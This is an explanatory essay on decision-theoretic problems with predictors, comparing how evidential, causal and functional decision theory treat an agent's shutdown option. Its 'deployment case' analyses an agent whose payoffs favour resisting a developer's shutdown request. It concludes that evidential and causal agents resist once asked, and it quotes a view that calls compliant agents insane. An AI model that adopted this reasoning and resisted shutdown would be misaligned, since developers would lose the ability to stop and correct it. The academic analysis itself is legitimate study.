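# Shutdown options in decision theory when the agent's choice is predicted by others

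## The decision problem: an agent that may shut down and a party that predicts it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Some of its problems involve a predictor, a party that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on that forecast before the agent chooses. The agent knows about the predictor. Philosophers have argued over such problems since 1969, mostly using examples about boxes of money or doomed travellers. A shutdown option lets the agent end its own activity, and the agent knows what doing so is worth to it, whatever the predictor forecast. An agent with this option has to weigh that known value against several ways of carrying on, whose success depends on the forecast.

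Newcomb's problem is the oldest of the prediction problems, and it contains all the parts of a decision problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it. An agent stands before a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and she may take the opaque box alone or both. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. Her acts are the options she can choose between. The states are the possible facts that affect how her acts turn out, which here are the two possible predictions. An act and a state together fix an outcome, and the payoff is a number for how good she judges that outcome to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets this out as a table with acts as rows and states as columns. If the predictor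 expected her to take one box, taking one pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,001,000. If it expected her to take both, taking one pays nothing and taking both pays $1,000.

How much the forecast matters depends on the predictor's reliability, r, which is the probability that the prediction matches the choice, whichever choice the agent makes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives Newcomb's predictor a record of 99% correct forecasts, but a good record alone does not establish r. If 99 people in 100 take one box, a predictor that always forecasts "one box" will be right 99% of the time, but it will be wrong about everyone who takes both boxes, and they will find the million there. The words "whichever choice the agent makes" rule out such predictors. *An argument against causal decision theory* (Spencer, 2021) includes the same condition in a related problem,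 where the agent's confidence in a correct prediction is 0.9 overall and 0.9 given each of the available acts. The source of the predictor's accuracy can stay open for now, since it may work from notes, a sound theory of psychology or a simulation of the agent.

When r is 0.99, two ways of using Newcomb's table support different choices. In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. But if the prediction is correct, the agent gets $1,000,000 if she takes one box and $1,000 if she takes both.

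Comparing acts column by column is plainly a bad method when the act causes the state. Spencer and Wells (2019), in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, illustrate this with an extortionist who will smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. Whether the windshield ends up whole or broken, she would rather have kept the $10, so the comparison favours refusing. That is absurd when a new windshield costs $1,000, because her payment determines whether the windshield is broken. A choice of boxes does not affect the state, since the money is already there or it isn't. The choice is still very good evidence about the state, and decision theorists disagree about how to treat that evidence.

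Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent judges each act by how good she should expect the world to be given that she chooses it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she compares the effects of her acts and holds fixed whatever they cannot cause, including the prediction. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, she compares the possible outputs of her decision procedure. She takes into account every place where someone runs or models that procedure, so an accurate prediction varies with her act.

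### What it means to value one's own shutdown

An agent can assign a payoff to an outcome in which it no longer exists or no longer runs if payoffs represent how much it wants an outcome rather than what it experiences. Spencer and Wells take outcomes to be propositions that specify everything desirable or undesirable that might follow from the choice. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a broad account on which utilities are rational degrees of desire towards propositions. "The agent stops at noon and somebody else finishes the work" is such a proposition. An agent can rank it against others without expecting to be there afterwards, much as people do when they write their wills.

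As Spencer and Wells note, the payoffs are unique only up to a positive affine transformation. Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. A payoff of 40 for shutdown is therefore meaningful only relative to other payoffs. If a ruined plan is worth 0 and a successful one 100, the agent would be indifferent between shutting down and a lottery ticket with a 40% chance of full success and a 60% chance of ruin, provided that nobody had made any predictions about its choice. A payoff of 40 doesn't imply that the agent fears ending or wishes for it. An agent that cares only about its task could assign 40 to shutdown because stopping leaves the task partly done, while a ruined plan leaves nothing.

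*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) provides a precedent for assigning a positive value to an agent's own end. In its Death on Olympus problem, a person who values immortality at $1,000 can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, so dying on Olympus has a net value of $500, while dying anywhere else is worth nothing. The climb is not quite a shutdown option, because its value depends on the prediction and a shutdown option's value does not. She dies on the mountain only if Death expected to find her there. Otherwise she survives, for a net value of −$1.

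### The sabotage case

Suppose an agent can pursue plan A, pursue plan B or shut itself down. A predictor that wants to thwart the agent has already predicted its choice and spoiled whichever plan it expected the agent to pursue. If the predictor expected the agent to shut down, each plan keeps half its value. Shutting down is worth 40 whatever the predictor expected.

| The agent's act | Prediction: plan A | Prediction: plan B | Prediction: shutdown |
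|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Plan B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Shutdown | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The numbers come from Spencer and Wells, who call their problem the Frustrater. The agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate the agent has divided $100 between the two boxes. If he expected the agent to take box A, all the money is in box B; if he expected box B, it is all in box A; if he expected the envelope, each box holds $50. Treating the envelope as shutdown is an addition to Spencer and Wells's problem, but it changes none of the payoffs. Arguments about the envelope therefore apply to shutdown as well, as long as the value of 40 includes everything the agent cares about in stopping.

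Whatever the predictor forecast, at least one plan yields more than the 40 from shutdown. If it forecast one of the plans, the other yields 100, and if it forecast shutdown, both yield 50. But the agent does not know which plan that is, and if the predictor is reliable, choosing a plan is evidence that it is the spoiled one. Shutdown is the only act whose payoff the agent knows in advance. In Spencer's terms, the decision "guarantees" 40, meaning that there is a particular option the agent knows would yield 40 if chosen.

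This reasoning depends on the predictor being accurate. If it chose among the three forecasts at random with equal probability, either plan would be worth 50 on average, and the agent would have no reason to shut down for 40. With three acts, r also doesn't specify how wrong forecasts are split between the two acts the agent didn't choose. When the agent pursues plan A and the forecast was wrong, the agent gets 100 if the forecast was plan B and 50 if the forecast was shutdown. An exact calculation therefore needs an assumption about how often each error occurs.

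### The story without the safe option

Without the third act, the problem is a much older story. Gibbard and Harper (1978) brought it into decision theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, but a version already appears in Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*, and John O'Hara printed that version at the front of his 1934 novel *Appointment in Samarra*. In Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus*, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then recovers and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." That night the terrified man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo. The next day Death knocks on the door of the room where he is hiding. The man protests that he thought Death would look for him in Damascus. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man there because he knew he was to find him in Aleppo the next day.

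Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by supposing that the man knows how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, compiled weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, that gives a time and a place. A person dies if and only if the book correctly states the city he will be in at that time. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* stresses that Death has forecast where the man's decision will take him and does not follow him about. So if the man finds himself settling on Damascus, he has strong evidence that the book lists Damascus and that he would be safe in Aleppo. If he leans towards Aleppo, he has strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo and that he would be safe in Damascus. The decision is unstable, meaning that leaning towards one option makes another look better.

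If survival counts as 100 and death as 0, the man's table is the upper left corner of the sabotage table. Damascus is plan A and Aleppo is plan B. Death waits in the city where he expects the man, which corresponds to sabotaging that plan. The sabotage case adds a row for a safe act, worth 40 whatever the prediction, and a column for the prediction that the agent will take it. With only two cities to choose from, the man can hardly be criticized for picking either one (assuming the journey is free), but an agent that passes up a sure 40 for a plan it expects to fail could at least be accused of making a mistake.

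### The deployment case

A predictor need not be hostile. Suppose a developer has built an agent and wants to run it only if it will stop on request. The developer obtains a forecast of the agent's response to such a request and switches the agent on only if the forecast is that it would shut down. The agent's payoff is 0 if it never runs, 60 if it runs for a while and then complies, and 100 if it runs and resists the request.

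| The agent's act on request | Prediction: it complies (switched on) | Prediction: it resists (not switched on) |
|---|---|---|
| Comply and shut down | 60 | 0 |
| Resist | 100 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the agent is never switched on and never receives the request, so the rows describe what it would have done if the request had come. In the left-hand column, complying is a shutdown option in the full sense, because when the request arrives the agent knows that stopping is worth 60 and no forecast can change that.

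The decision problem has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker, a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit that Yudkowsky and Soares retell with numbers. An agent is dying in the desert, and her death would be equivalent to losing $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy and will leave behind anyone she expects not to pay. The question is whether the agent should pay once she is safely in the city.

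The hitchhiker's lift corresponds to the agent being switched on, and her payment corresponds to compliance. In both problems the agent makes the sacrifice after the benefit has arrived, but the sacrifices differ greatly in size. On a scale where dying in the desert is 0 and a free ride is 100, paying scores 99.9. Complying scores 60 in the shutdown problem, so the hitchhiker gives up a thousandth of what was at stake and the agent gives up two fifths. The conviction that the hitchhiker should obviously pay may rest partly on how small the sum is.

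### What shutting down does in each case

In the sabotage case, an agent that shuts down gets 40 whether or not the predictor expected it to, as the bottom row of the table shows. Its payoff therefore doesn't depend on what the predictor has done to the plans.

The deployment case works the other way round. The agent is switched on only if the predictor forecasts that it will shut down when asked, and a disposition to shut down makes that forecast likely. Once the request comes, shutting down brings the agent no further benefit and leaves it 40 worse off than resisting would. An agent disposed to resist cannot count on the predictor making a mistake, because with r at 0.99 only one such agent in a hundred receives the request.

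The two cases also differ in what the agent knows. An agent facing sabotage has to choose without knowing which column it is in. An agent that hears the deployment request can work out its column, because it would not be running unless the forecast had been that it would comply. For the forecast to matter to its choice, it has to matter even though the agent already knows what it was. That is a stranger demand than anything in the sabotage case, and a reason for shutting down in one case may not count in the other. EDT, CDT and FDT disagree about both cases, and two of them agree about sabotage but disagree about deployment.

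## Evidential decision theory: choosing by what each choice indicates

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave EDT its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes his formula as a weighted average over the possible states S₁, S₂ and so on:

EU(A) = Σᵢ D(Sᵢ & A) × P(Sᵢ | A)

D(Sᵢ & A) is the desirability of doing A in state Sᵢ, as listed in the payoff table. P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of that state given that the agent does A. The agent picks the act with the highest total. The total is the same whether A causes a state or is merely correlated with it.

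### Shutting down under sabotage

Suppose that in the sabotage case the predictor's errors split evenly, so that each of the two wrong forecasts has probability (1 − r)/2. With the payoffs from the sabotage table, plan A is then worth:

0 × r + 100 × (1 − r)/2 + 50 × (1 − r)/2 = 75(1 − r)

Plan B has the same value, and shutdown is worth 40 at any r. When r is 0.95, each plan is worth 3.75, so the agent shuts down. The plans and shutdown have equal value when r is 7/15, or about 0.47, and the agent prefers shutdown at any higher r. This threshold is low, since a predictor that guessed at random among the three acts would be right a third of the time.

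Assuming an even split of errors hardly matters if the predictor is accurate. If every wrong forecast were for the other plan, a plan would be worth 100(1 − r) and the threshold would be 0.6. If every wrong forecast were for shutdown, a plan would be worth 50(1 − r) and the threshold would be 0.2. At r = 0.95, a plan is therefore worth between 2.5 and 5, however the errors are split.

### The deployment case, before and after the agent knows

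Once the request to shut down arrives, the agent assigns probability 1 to compliance having been forecast, whether it complies or resists. It therefore compares 60 for complying with 100 for resisting, and resists.

The agent's choice would ordinarily be strong evidence about the forecast, but here the agent already has better evidence, and its choice adds nothing. Philosophers call this "screening off". An observation screens off an act from a state when, given the observation, the act no longer changes the state's probability.

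Now suppose the developer has filed the forecast but not yet acted on it, and the agent must decide how it would respond to a request. The agent runs only if the developer forecast compliance, which has probability r if the agent would comply and 1 − r if it would resist. Complying is therefore worth 60r and resisting 100(1 − r), so complying is worth more when r exceeds 0.625.

| Reliability r | Sabotage: a plan | Sabotage: shutdown | Deployment, forecast unknown: comply | Deployment, forecast unknown: resist |
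|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 22.5 | 40 | 42 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 3.75 | 40 | 57 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 40 | 59.4 | 1 |

At r = 0.95, an agent whose preferences stay the same wants to comply before it learns the forecast but resists afterward. The forecast is about the later choice, so an EDT agent that cannot bind itself should expect a forecast of resistance and a payoff of about 5. It would give up as much as 52 to be able to commit to complying.

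*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) discusses Optional Newcomb, a version of Newcomb's problem with the same feature. The experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent that sees the contents takes both boxes whatever it sees, so a reliable predictor will have left the opaque box empty. If the agent doesn't look, it takes one box and probably finds the million. It therefore pays the dollar to avoid seeing the contents. In the deployment case, the agent has no such option once the request has come.

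### The case for evidential reasoning

Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT, but they state its appeal fairly. An agent estimating how well plan A would go needs to consider only the worlds in which it pursues plan A, and a reliable predictor has spoiled the plan in nearly all of them. To weight the forecasts differently, the agent would have to ignore something it knows about the situation it is evaluating.

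The formula also gives the same answer however one divides the states, which Khan counts as a merit. If two states, "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", replace the three forecasts, the value of a plan is still 75(1 − r). By contrast, many versions of CDT require states that are independent of the act, so whoever sets up the problem must correctly identify what the act can affect before calculating any values.

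EDT can also be judged by how well its followers do. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that authors often claim one decision theory outperforms another without defining what it means to perform well. For the sabotage case, a simple measure is the average payoff of agents that make a given choice. At r = 0.95, agents that shut down average 40 and agents that pursue a plan average 3.75. Philosophers call this kind of argument "Why ain'cha rich?"

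Causal decision theorists can answer this argument in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers leave richer because they are the ones who find a million waiting, and anyone who finds it would do even better by taking both boxes. Isaacs and Levinstein describe the causalist's point as being that it is irrelevant that evidentialists tend to face better options. But that answer isn't available in the sabotage case. An agent that the predictor expected to shut down could get at most 50, while one that it expected to pursue a plan could get 100 from the other plan. Agents that pursue a plan therefore tend to face better options, yet they end up with less than agents that shut down.

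In the deployment case, the same measure counts against EDT. Agents that resist when the request arrives average 5, while agents that comply average 57. An evidentialist who relies on track records to defend shutdown under sabotage needs to explain why they don't count against EDT here.

### Managing the news

The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" and "commends the ostrich as ...". The standard illustration is the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. In many versions, smoking itself does no harm. Sjölander draws the problem as a diagram with one arrow from the lesion to smoking and another to cancer. Statisticians call this confounding, when two things go together because a third causes both.

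Suppose the pleasure of smoking has a value of 10 and cancer has a value of −100. Among smokers 60% get cancer, among non-smokers 20%, and the lesion accounts for the whole difference. Jeffrey's formula gives smoking a value of 10 − 60 = −50 and abstaining a value of −20, so the agent abstains. But abstaining doesn't change whether the agent has the lesion, so the agent gives up the pleasure of smoking and gains only evidence that it is less likely to get cancer.

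An agent that shuts down under sabotage may not be making this mistake. The abstainer abstains because doing so is good news about the lesion. Shutting down also indicates something good, that both plans are still half intact, but the agent gets 40 whether or not they are. The evidence about the forecast affects its choice only by making the plans look bad. The criticism fits the deployment case much better. An agent that decides to comply after the developer has filed the forecast does so because complying is a sign that the forecast was favourable.

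Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right that EDT agents manage the news, but that Newcomb's problem was a poor example. FDT agents also take one box, and they don't do it for the sake of good news, so one-boxing alone doesn't show that an agent is managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein's own example has no mysterious predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin in private and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and is otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to guarantee a red light in any later round. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red.

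If John sees a red light and is someone who doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, it is about 0.867, because he may be in the second round looking at a light he rigged himself, which carries no information about the coin. An EDT agent therefore pays, provided that it values avoiding torture at more than about $60, since the probability is 0.033 lower if it pays and paying costs at most $2. But the coin has already landed, and those who pay are tortured exactly as often as those who don't. They only see more red lights, which makes each one weaker evidence of torture. CDT and FDT agents both keep the dollar.

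The calculation depends on how John should reason about which round he is in. On a minority view, seeing red tells him only that he sees red at least once, so paying would not improve his outlook. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by using a second coin flip to set which round's light is bright and which is dim, so that no two of his experiences are alike. The figures of 0.867 and 0.9 come from that version.

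In this case "Why ain'cha rich?" counts against EDT, since payers end up with less money and the same amount of torture. This is a serious problem for EDT as a general account of rational choice, but less of a problem for its verdict on sabotage, where the average payoffs and the evidential values agree. One could give up EDT and still think that the agent should shut down. Some philosophers want to keep part of what EDT gets right. Kment's *Decision, causality, and predetermination* holds that Newcomb cases support CDT while examples from the philosopher Arif Ahmed support EDT, and proposes a new account to cover both.

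### Tickles and metatickles

The philosopher Ellery Eells tried to defend EDT against the smoking lesion problem without changing the formula. He argued that the lesion can lead a rational person to smoke only by making him want to. If he notices the craving before he decides, he already has whatever evidence his smoking would provide. His probability of cancer is then c whether or not he smokes. Smoking is worth 10 − 100c and abstaining is worth −100c, so he smokes.

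A "tickle" is a noticeable signal of this sort. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) gives the example of a literal tickle in the left little finger, which a person feels if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Such signals may not always exist, but Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a "metatickle", T, a full description of its own beliefs and desires. Given T, the act is equally probable whether or not the common cause is present. Independence is symmetric, so given T the common cause is also equally probable whatever the agent does. It follows that P(S | A & T) = P(S | T). The metatickle screens off the act, so an EDT agent takes both of Newcomb's boxes.

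Lewis accepted that this works for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge, but argued that decision theory should also serve people who cannot quite tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger answers that the point is to compare the best versions of the theories, and that any decision theory is demanding for real people.

A harder problem is explaining how the agent acquires its metatickle. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent becomes more confident of choosing whichever act currently looks better. He assumed that the correlation between act and prediction fades as the agent approaches certainty about its choice. An agent that starts undecided in Newcomb's problem then becomes nearly sure of taking one box, but the weakening correlation keeps it from becoming certain. In Huttegger's model, the correlation instead fades as the agent learns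 about its own attitudes, even while it remains undecided, and the agent ends up certain to take both boxes.

Huttegger doesn't claim that this always happens. If the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does, some of the correlation can survive any amount of reflection. He considers this an uncomfortable position, because the agent must think that something besides its beliefs, desires and decision rule is influencing its choice.

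In other cases self-knowledge doesn't help. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes one to which Eells's defence does not apply, and Yudkowsky and Soares develop such a case under the name XOR blackmail. An honest and accurate predictor writes to a homeowner who fears she has termites. He tells her that he sent the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has termites, or she will pay him. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that she has no termites. An EDT agent pays even if it knows its own inclinations perfectly, because the evidence comes from the act of paying, not from an inclination to pay. The same is true of John and the red light.

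Khan applied Huttegger's model to *Death in Damascus*. On the usual view, plain EDT favours neither city when travel is free. Khan reports that deliberation in this symmetric version has many resting points and is less stable at the extremes of belief than in the version where travel has a price.

Most of her paper concerns that second, asymmetric version. Tereza values survival at 10, and fleeing to Aleppo costs her 1. Plain EDT has her stay, since Death will probably find her either way and staying saves the fare. Let x be her probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and y her probability that he is there if she flees. Staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9 − 10y, so she is indifferent when x + y = 0.9. Khan assumes that as Tereza reflects, x and y move towards each other at the same pace, so their sum stays the same. She ends up certain to stay if the sum is above 0.9 and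 certain to flee if it is below. If Death is equally reliable about both cities, the sum is 1, so she stays.

Some causal decision theorists say Tereza should flee with probability 0.474. In Khan's model, an evidentialist reaches that probability only if she starts there with x + y at exactly 0.9, or if the two adjustment processes run at precisely matched speeds. Khan concludes that metatickles have not reconciled EDT with CDT when a decision is unstable.

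### Shutdown for an agent that watches its own inclinations

If a metatickle screens off the forecast completely, EDT no longer favours shutdown in the sabotage case. Let a, b and s be the probabilities that the predictor forecast plan A, plan B and shutdown, given everything the agent has noticed about itself. Plan A is worth 100b + 50s and plan B is worth 100a + 50s. Since a, b and s sum to 1, the two values sum to 100, so at least one plan is worth 50 or more, while shutdown is worth only 40. EDT also stops favouring compliance in the deployment case, even before the agent knows whether it will run, because complying is worth 60q and resisting is worth 100q, where q is the probability that the forecast was compliance.

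An evidentialist who uses Eells's defence everywhere escapes the smoking lesion but loses the argument for shutting down. She need not use it everywhere. When a lesion works only through a craving, the smoker can notice that craving, but a predictor may have modelled the agent's whole course of thought, including the moment when it notices its inclination and reconsiders. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) makes something like this a condition of any valid Newcomb problem: nothing a participant knows, including an initial inclination she feels, should change her confidence that the prediction matches her choice. Neal argues for taking both boxes in every realistic version, so the condition isn't special pleading for evidentialism. If the sabotage case meets it, r is still 0.95 after any amount of introspection, and the agent still shuts down.

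In an intermediate case, the agent has noticed which way it leans, and the predictor foresaw its final choice with probability w and otherwise foresaw only the leaning. If the agent leans towards shutdown and switches to a plan, it can expect 50(1 − w), which is less than 40 once w exceeds 0.2. If it leans towards plan A and switches to plan B, it can expect 100(1 − w), which is less than 40 only once w exceeds 0.6. When w is between 0.2 and 0.6, the outcome depends on where deliberation began, as it did with Tereza. An agent leaning towards shutdown goes through with it, while one leaning towards plan A tries plan B.

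The formula also fails if self-observation makes the agent certain of its choice. Soares and Fallenstein point out that conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has probability zero. An agent certain that it will shut down cannot calculate what either plan would be worth, so it has to keep some doubt about its choice to compare its options.

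## Causal decision theory: why it keeps running and can fail to settle

An agent that follows CDT holds fixed everything its act cannot influence. David Lewis made this precise with the idea of a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how everything the agent cares about depends, or fails to depend, on what it does now. Writing K₁, K₂ and so on for the possible hypotheses, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula, here in the notation already used for Jeffrey's:

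U(A) = Σᵢ D(Kᵢ & A) × P(Kᵢ)

Jeffrey weights each state by its probability given the act, while Lewis uses its unconditional probability, so his weights are the same for every act. The sabotage case has three hypotheses, one for each column of the table.

The formula goes wrong if the states depend on the act. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius gives the example of Harry, who is 90% sure that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. If the states are the two possible results of the game, the Yankees bet is worth 70 cents and the Red Sox bet is worth −70 cents. If Harry instead uses the states "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet is a dollar better in each state, so it looks better however unlikely the Red Sox are to win. Using these states is a mistake because Harry's choice of bet helps determine whether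 he wins.

A causalist thinks that dividing the sabotage case into "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong" makes the same mistake. The forecast already exists, so the agent's choice determines whether it was right.

### No beliefs favour shutdown under sabotage

Let a, b and s again be the agent's probabilities that the predictor forecast plan A, plan B and shutdown. Lewis's formula makes plan A worth 100b + 50s and plan B worth 100a + 50s, the same values as for an evidentialist whose self-knowledge screens off the forecast. These values sum to 100, so at least one plan is always worth 50 or more, and the agent never chooses shutdown, which is worth 40. For a causalist, this result doesn't require screening off, because her formula contains no probabilities conditional on the act. The proof also doesn't use the predictor's reliability, so the result holds even if the predictor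 never errs.

The agent's expectations about its own choice do affect which plan looks better. With r at 0.95 and errors split evenly, the values are:

| What the agent is nearly certain it will do | Value of plan A | Value of plan B | Value of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3.75 | 96.25 | 40 |
| Plan B | 96.25 | 3.75 | 40 |
| Shutdown | 50 | 50 | 40 |

A causalist compares the numbers within each row, and in every row some plan beats shutdown. An evidentialist judges each act by supposing that the agent chooses it, and so compares the numbers on the diagonal, which are 3.75, 3.75 and 40.

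The result depends on shutdown being worth less than 50. If it were worth 55, an agent nearly certain of shutting down would value each plan at 50 and go through with shutting down. The proof also assumes that the agent ranks acts only by their average payoff. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) argues that a risk-averse causalist can take the safe option in Spencer and Wells's problem.

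### Resisting the request, and binding oneself beforehand

In the deployment case, a CDT agent that has received the request resists, as an EDT agent does and for the same reason.

The two theories differ when the developer has filed the forecast but the agent hasn't learned what it was. The agent's response can no longer affect the forecast, so a causalist prefers resisting at this stage too, whereas an evidentialist prefers complying if r exceeds 0.625.

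Before the developer makes the forecast, a causalist wants to comply as well. If she can bind herself to comply later, she causes the developer to expect compliance. At r = 0.95 she would give up as much as 52 to do this. An EDT agent would give up the same amount, but it would stay willing to do so until it learned the forecast, whereas a causalist stops being willing once the developer has made it.

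Philosophers call such an arrangement "binding". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that an agent that binds itself turns its future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. He considers it uncontroversial that, before Newcomb's predictor acts, anyone who can commit to taking one box should do so.

The same goes for sabotage. An agent bound in advance to shut down gets 40, while one left free will pursue a plan and get 3.75 on average. A causal decision theorist would therefore give up as much as 36.25 to keep herself from making the choice later.

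The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes judging an agent's whole conduct, including how well it prepared, from judging an act given the agent's circumstances. Causalists can use this distinction to explain why an agent might reasonably give something up to acquire a disposition even though the act that disposition produces is irrational. An agent that could have bound itself and didn't has made a mistake, but if it is nevertheless switched on and asked to stop, resisting is still the better act in those circumstances.

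Arntzenius is harsher about a version of Newcomb's problem in which people see what the boxes hold before they choose. The predictor rewards those who would leave behind money they can see. Arntzenius calls these people insane, even though everyone can foresee that they will end up richer. By that standard, which FDT's defenders reject, agents that comply after being switched on are also insane, although they do better on average than those that resist.

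### Death in Damascus, one step at a time

The sabotage table is already unstable, because an agent nearly certain it will choose plan A prefers plan B, and vice versa. The two-city problem shows this more simply. Survival is worth 100 and death 0, and Death's appointment book is right with probability 0.95 whichever city the man chooses. Let x be the probability the man assigns to going to Aleppo. He then assigns probability 0.95x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.05 + 0.9x to the book listing Aleppo. Going to Aleppo is worth 95 − 90x, and staying in Damascus is worth 5 + 90x.

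Suppose he starts out 90% sure that he will stay. Suppose also that for each point by which one city looks better than the other, he becomes one percentage point more confident that he will choose it.

| Step | Probability he will go to Aleppo | Probability the book lists Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 86 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 21 | 79 |
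| 3 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 73 | 27 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 32 | 68 |

His preference reverses at every step. If he had to act after step 1, he would ride to Aleppo, and after step 2 he would stay. The swings shrink by a fifth at each step, and his probability approaches one half, where both cities are worth 50. Whether the swings shrink depends on how strongly he reacts. If he moved 1.2 percentage points for each point of difference in value, they would grow. If he adjusted his beliefs continuously in small amounts, he would approach one half without swinging at all.

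### Letting deliberation run

Skyrms's model of gradual deliberation generalizes this process. The agent compares the value of each act with the "status quo", which is the average value of its acts weighted by how likely it thinks it is to perform each one. It then raises the probability of the acts that look better than the status quo. Following Skyrms, Armendt (2019) says in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that such rules "seek the good".

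The process stops at a deliberational equilibrium, where all the acts the agent thinks it might perform are equally good and no act it has ruled out is better. In the symmetric version of *Death in Damascus*, the only equilibrium is one where the agent thinks it is equally likely to choose either city.

The split is uneven if the cities differ. Suppose the journey costs 10. Going to Aleppo is then worth 85 − 90x, which equals the value of staying when x is 4/9 and both are worth 45, so the man ends up 56% confident that he will stay. An evidentialist stays, because he values staying at 5 and going at −5. Now suppose instead that the journey is free, but Death is right about only 75% of those who stay and still right about 95% of those who leave. The man then settles at about 64% for Damascus, the city where Death is more often wrong.

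The sabotage case has only one equilibrium, in which the agent assigns probability one half to each of the two plans and zero to shutdown. Longer deliberation therefore cannot lead it to choose shutdown, the safe option. At this equilibrium, each plan is worth 50 given the agent's present beliefs about the forecast, before it learns which plan it will pursue. But the agent knows while it deliberates that it can expect to receive only 3.75, because the predictor probably foresaw whichever plan it ends up pursuing.

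Causalists disagree about what authority an equilibrium has. Arntzenius starts from Edith Piaf's maxim, named after her song about regretting nothing, which says that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. A man who has decided on Aleppo and believes he will go there violates this maxim, because he already thinks Damascus safer. Arntzenius therefore proposes that an ideally rational agent is always in equilibrium. Its decision is "mixed", meaning a set of probabilities for its own acts at the end of deliberation. He admits that this view is odd, because decision theory would then evaluate beliefs about acts instead of the acts themselves. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that the proposal calculates expected utilities incorrectly in many of the relevant cases. He tentatively prefers an alternative from the philosopher James Joyce.

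Joyce gets to the equilibrium from the principle that an agent should consider all free information relevant to its choice before choosing. The agent's own changing inclinations are such information, and in an unstable problem they keep providing more until the agent reaches equilibrium. There the remaining acts are tied, and the agent may pick any of them. As Armendt reads him, Joyce does not count foreseeable regret against the act the agent picks. The man in Damascus will have grounds for regret wherever he goes, so the prospect of regret gives him no reason to prefer either city.

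Armendt thinks CDT needs no rule about equilibrium. The theory gives the right answer for the agent's beliefs at each moment, and deliberation can reasonably end early if it takes time or effort. In practice, he recommends the shortcut "just pick", so that the agent doesn't have to compute an equilibrium when it knows the result will be a tie. Under sabotage, this works only after the agent has ruled out shutdown, since the tie is between the two plans.

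Schwarz points out in *Decision problems without equilibria* that an equilibrium may not exist. He treats indecision as a real state of mind that eventually causes one act or the other, somewhat as a coin toss would. If Death can foresee how the indecision will resolve, remaining undecided means certain death, while each city considered on its own still offers an even chance of survival. The agent then has reason to leave the undecided state, and also to abandon either city once it has chosen one.

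Schwarz sharpens the problem by supposing that Death foresees every resolution of indecision but only 60% of outright choices. Choosing a city outright then gives the agent a 40% chance of survival, while staying undecided gives none. Schwarz is tempted to say that the agent should choose outright, though he isn't sure. The problem doesn't arise if being undecided is only a matter of having certain probabilities for one's acts, but Schwarz complains that the theory then no longer explains what an undecided agent will do.

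### The Psychopath Button

Andy Egan presented a set of unstable problems in 2007 as counterexamples to CDT. In the best known, pressing a button would kill every psychopath. In Arntzenius's version, a man called Johnny would like a world without psychopaths but cares more about staying alive. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but he also believes that 90% of those who would press are psychopaths and that none of those who wouldn't press are.

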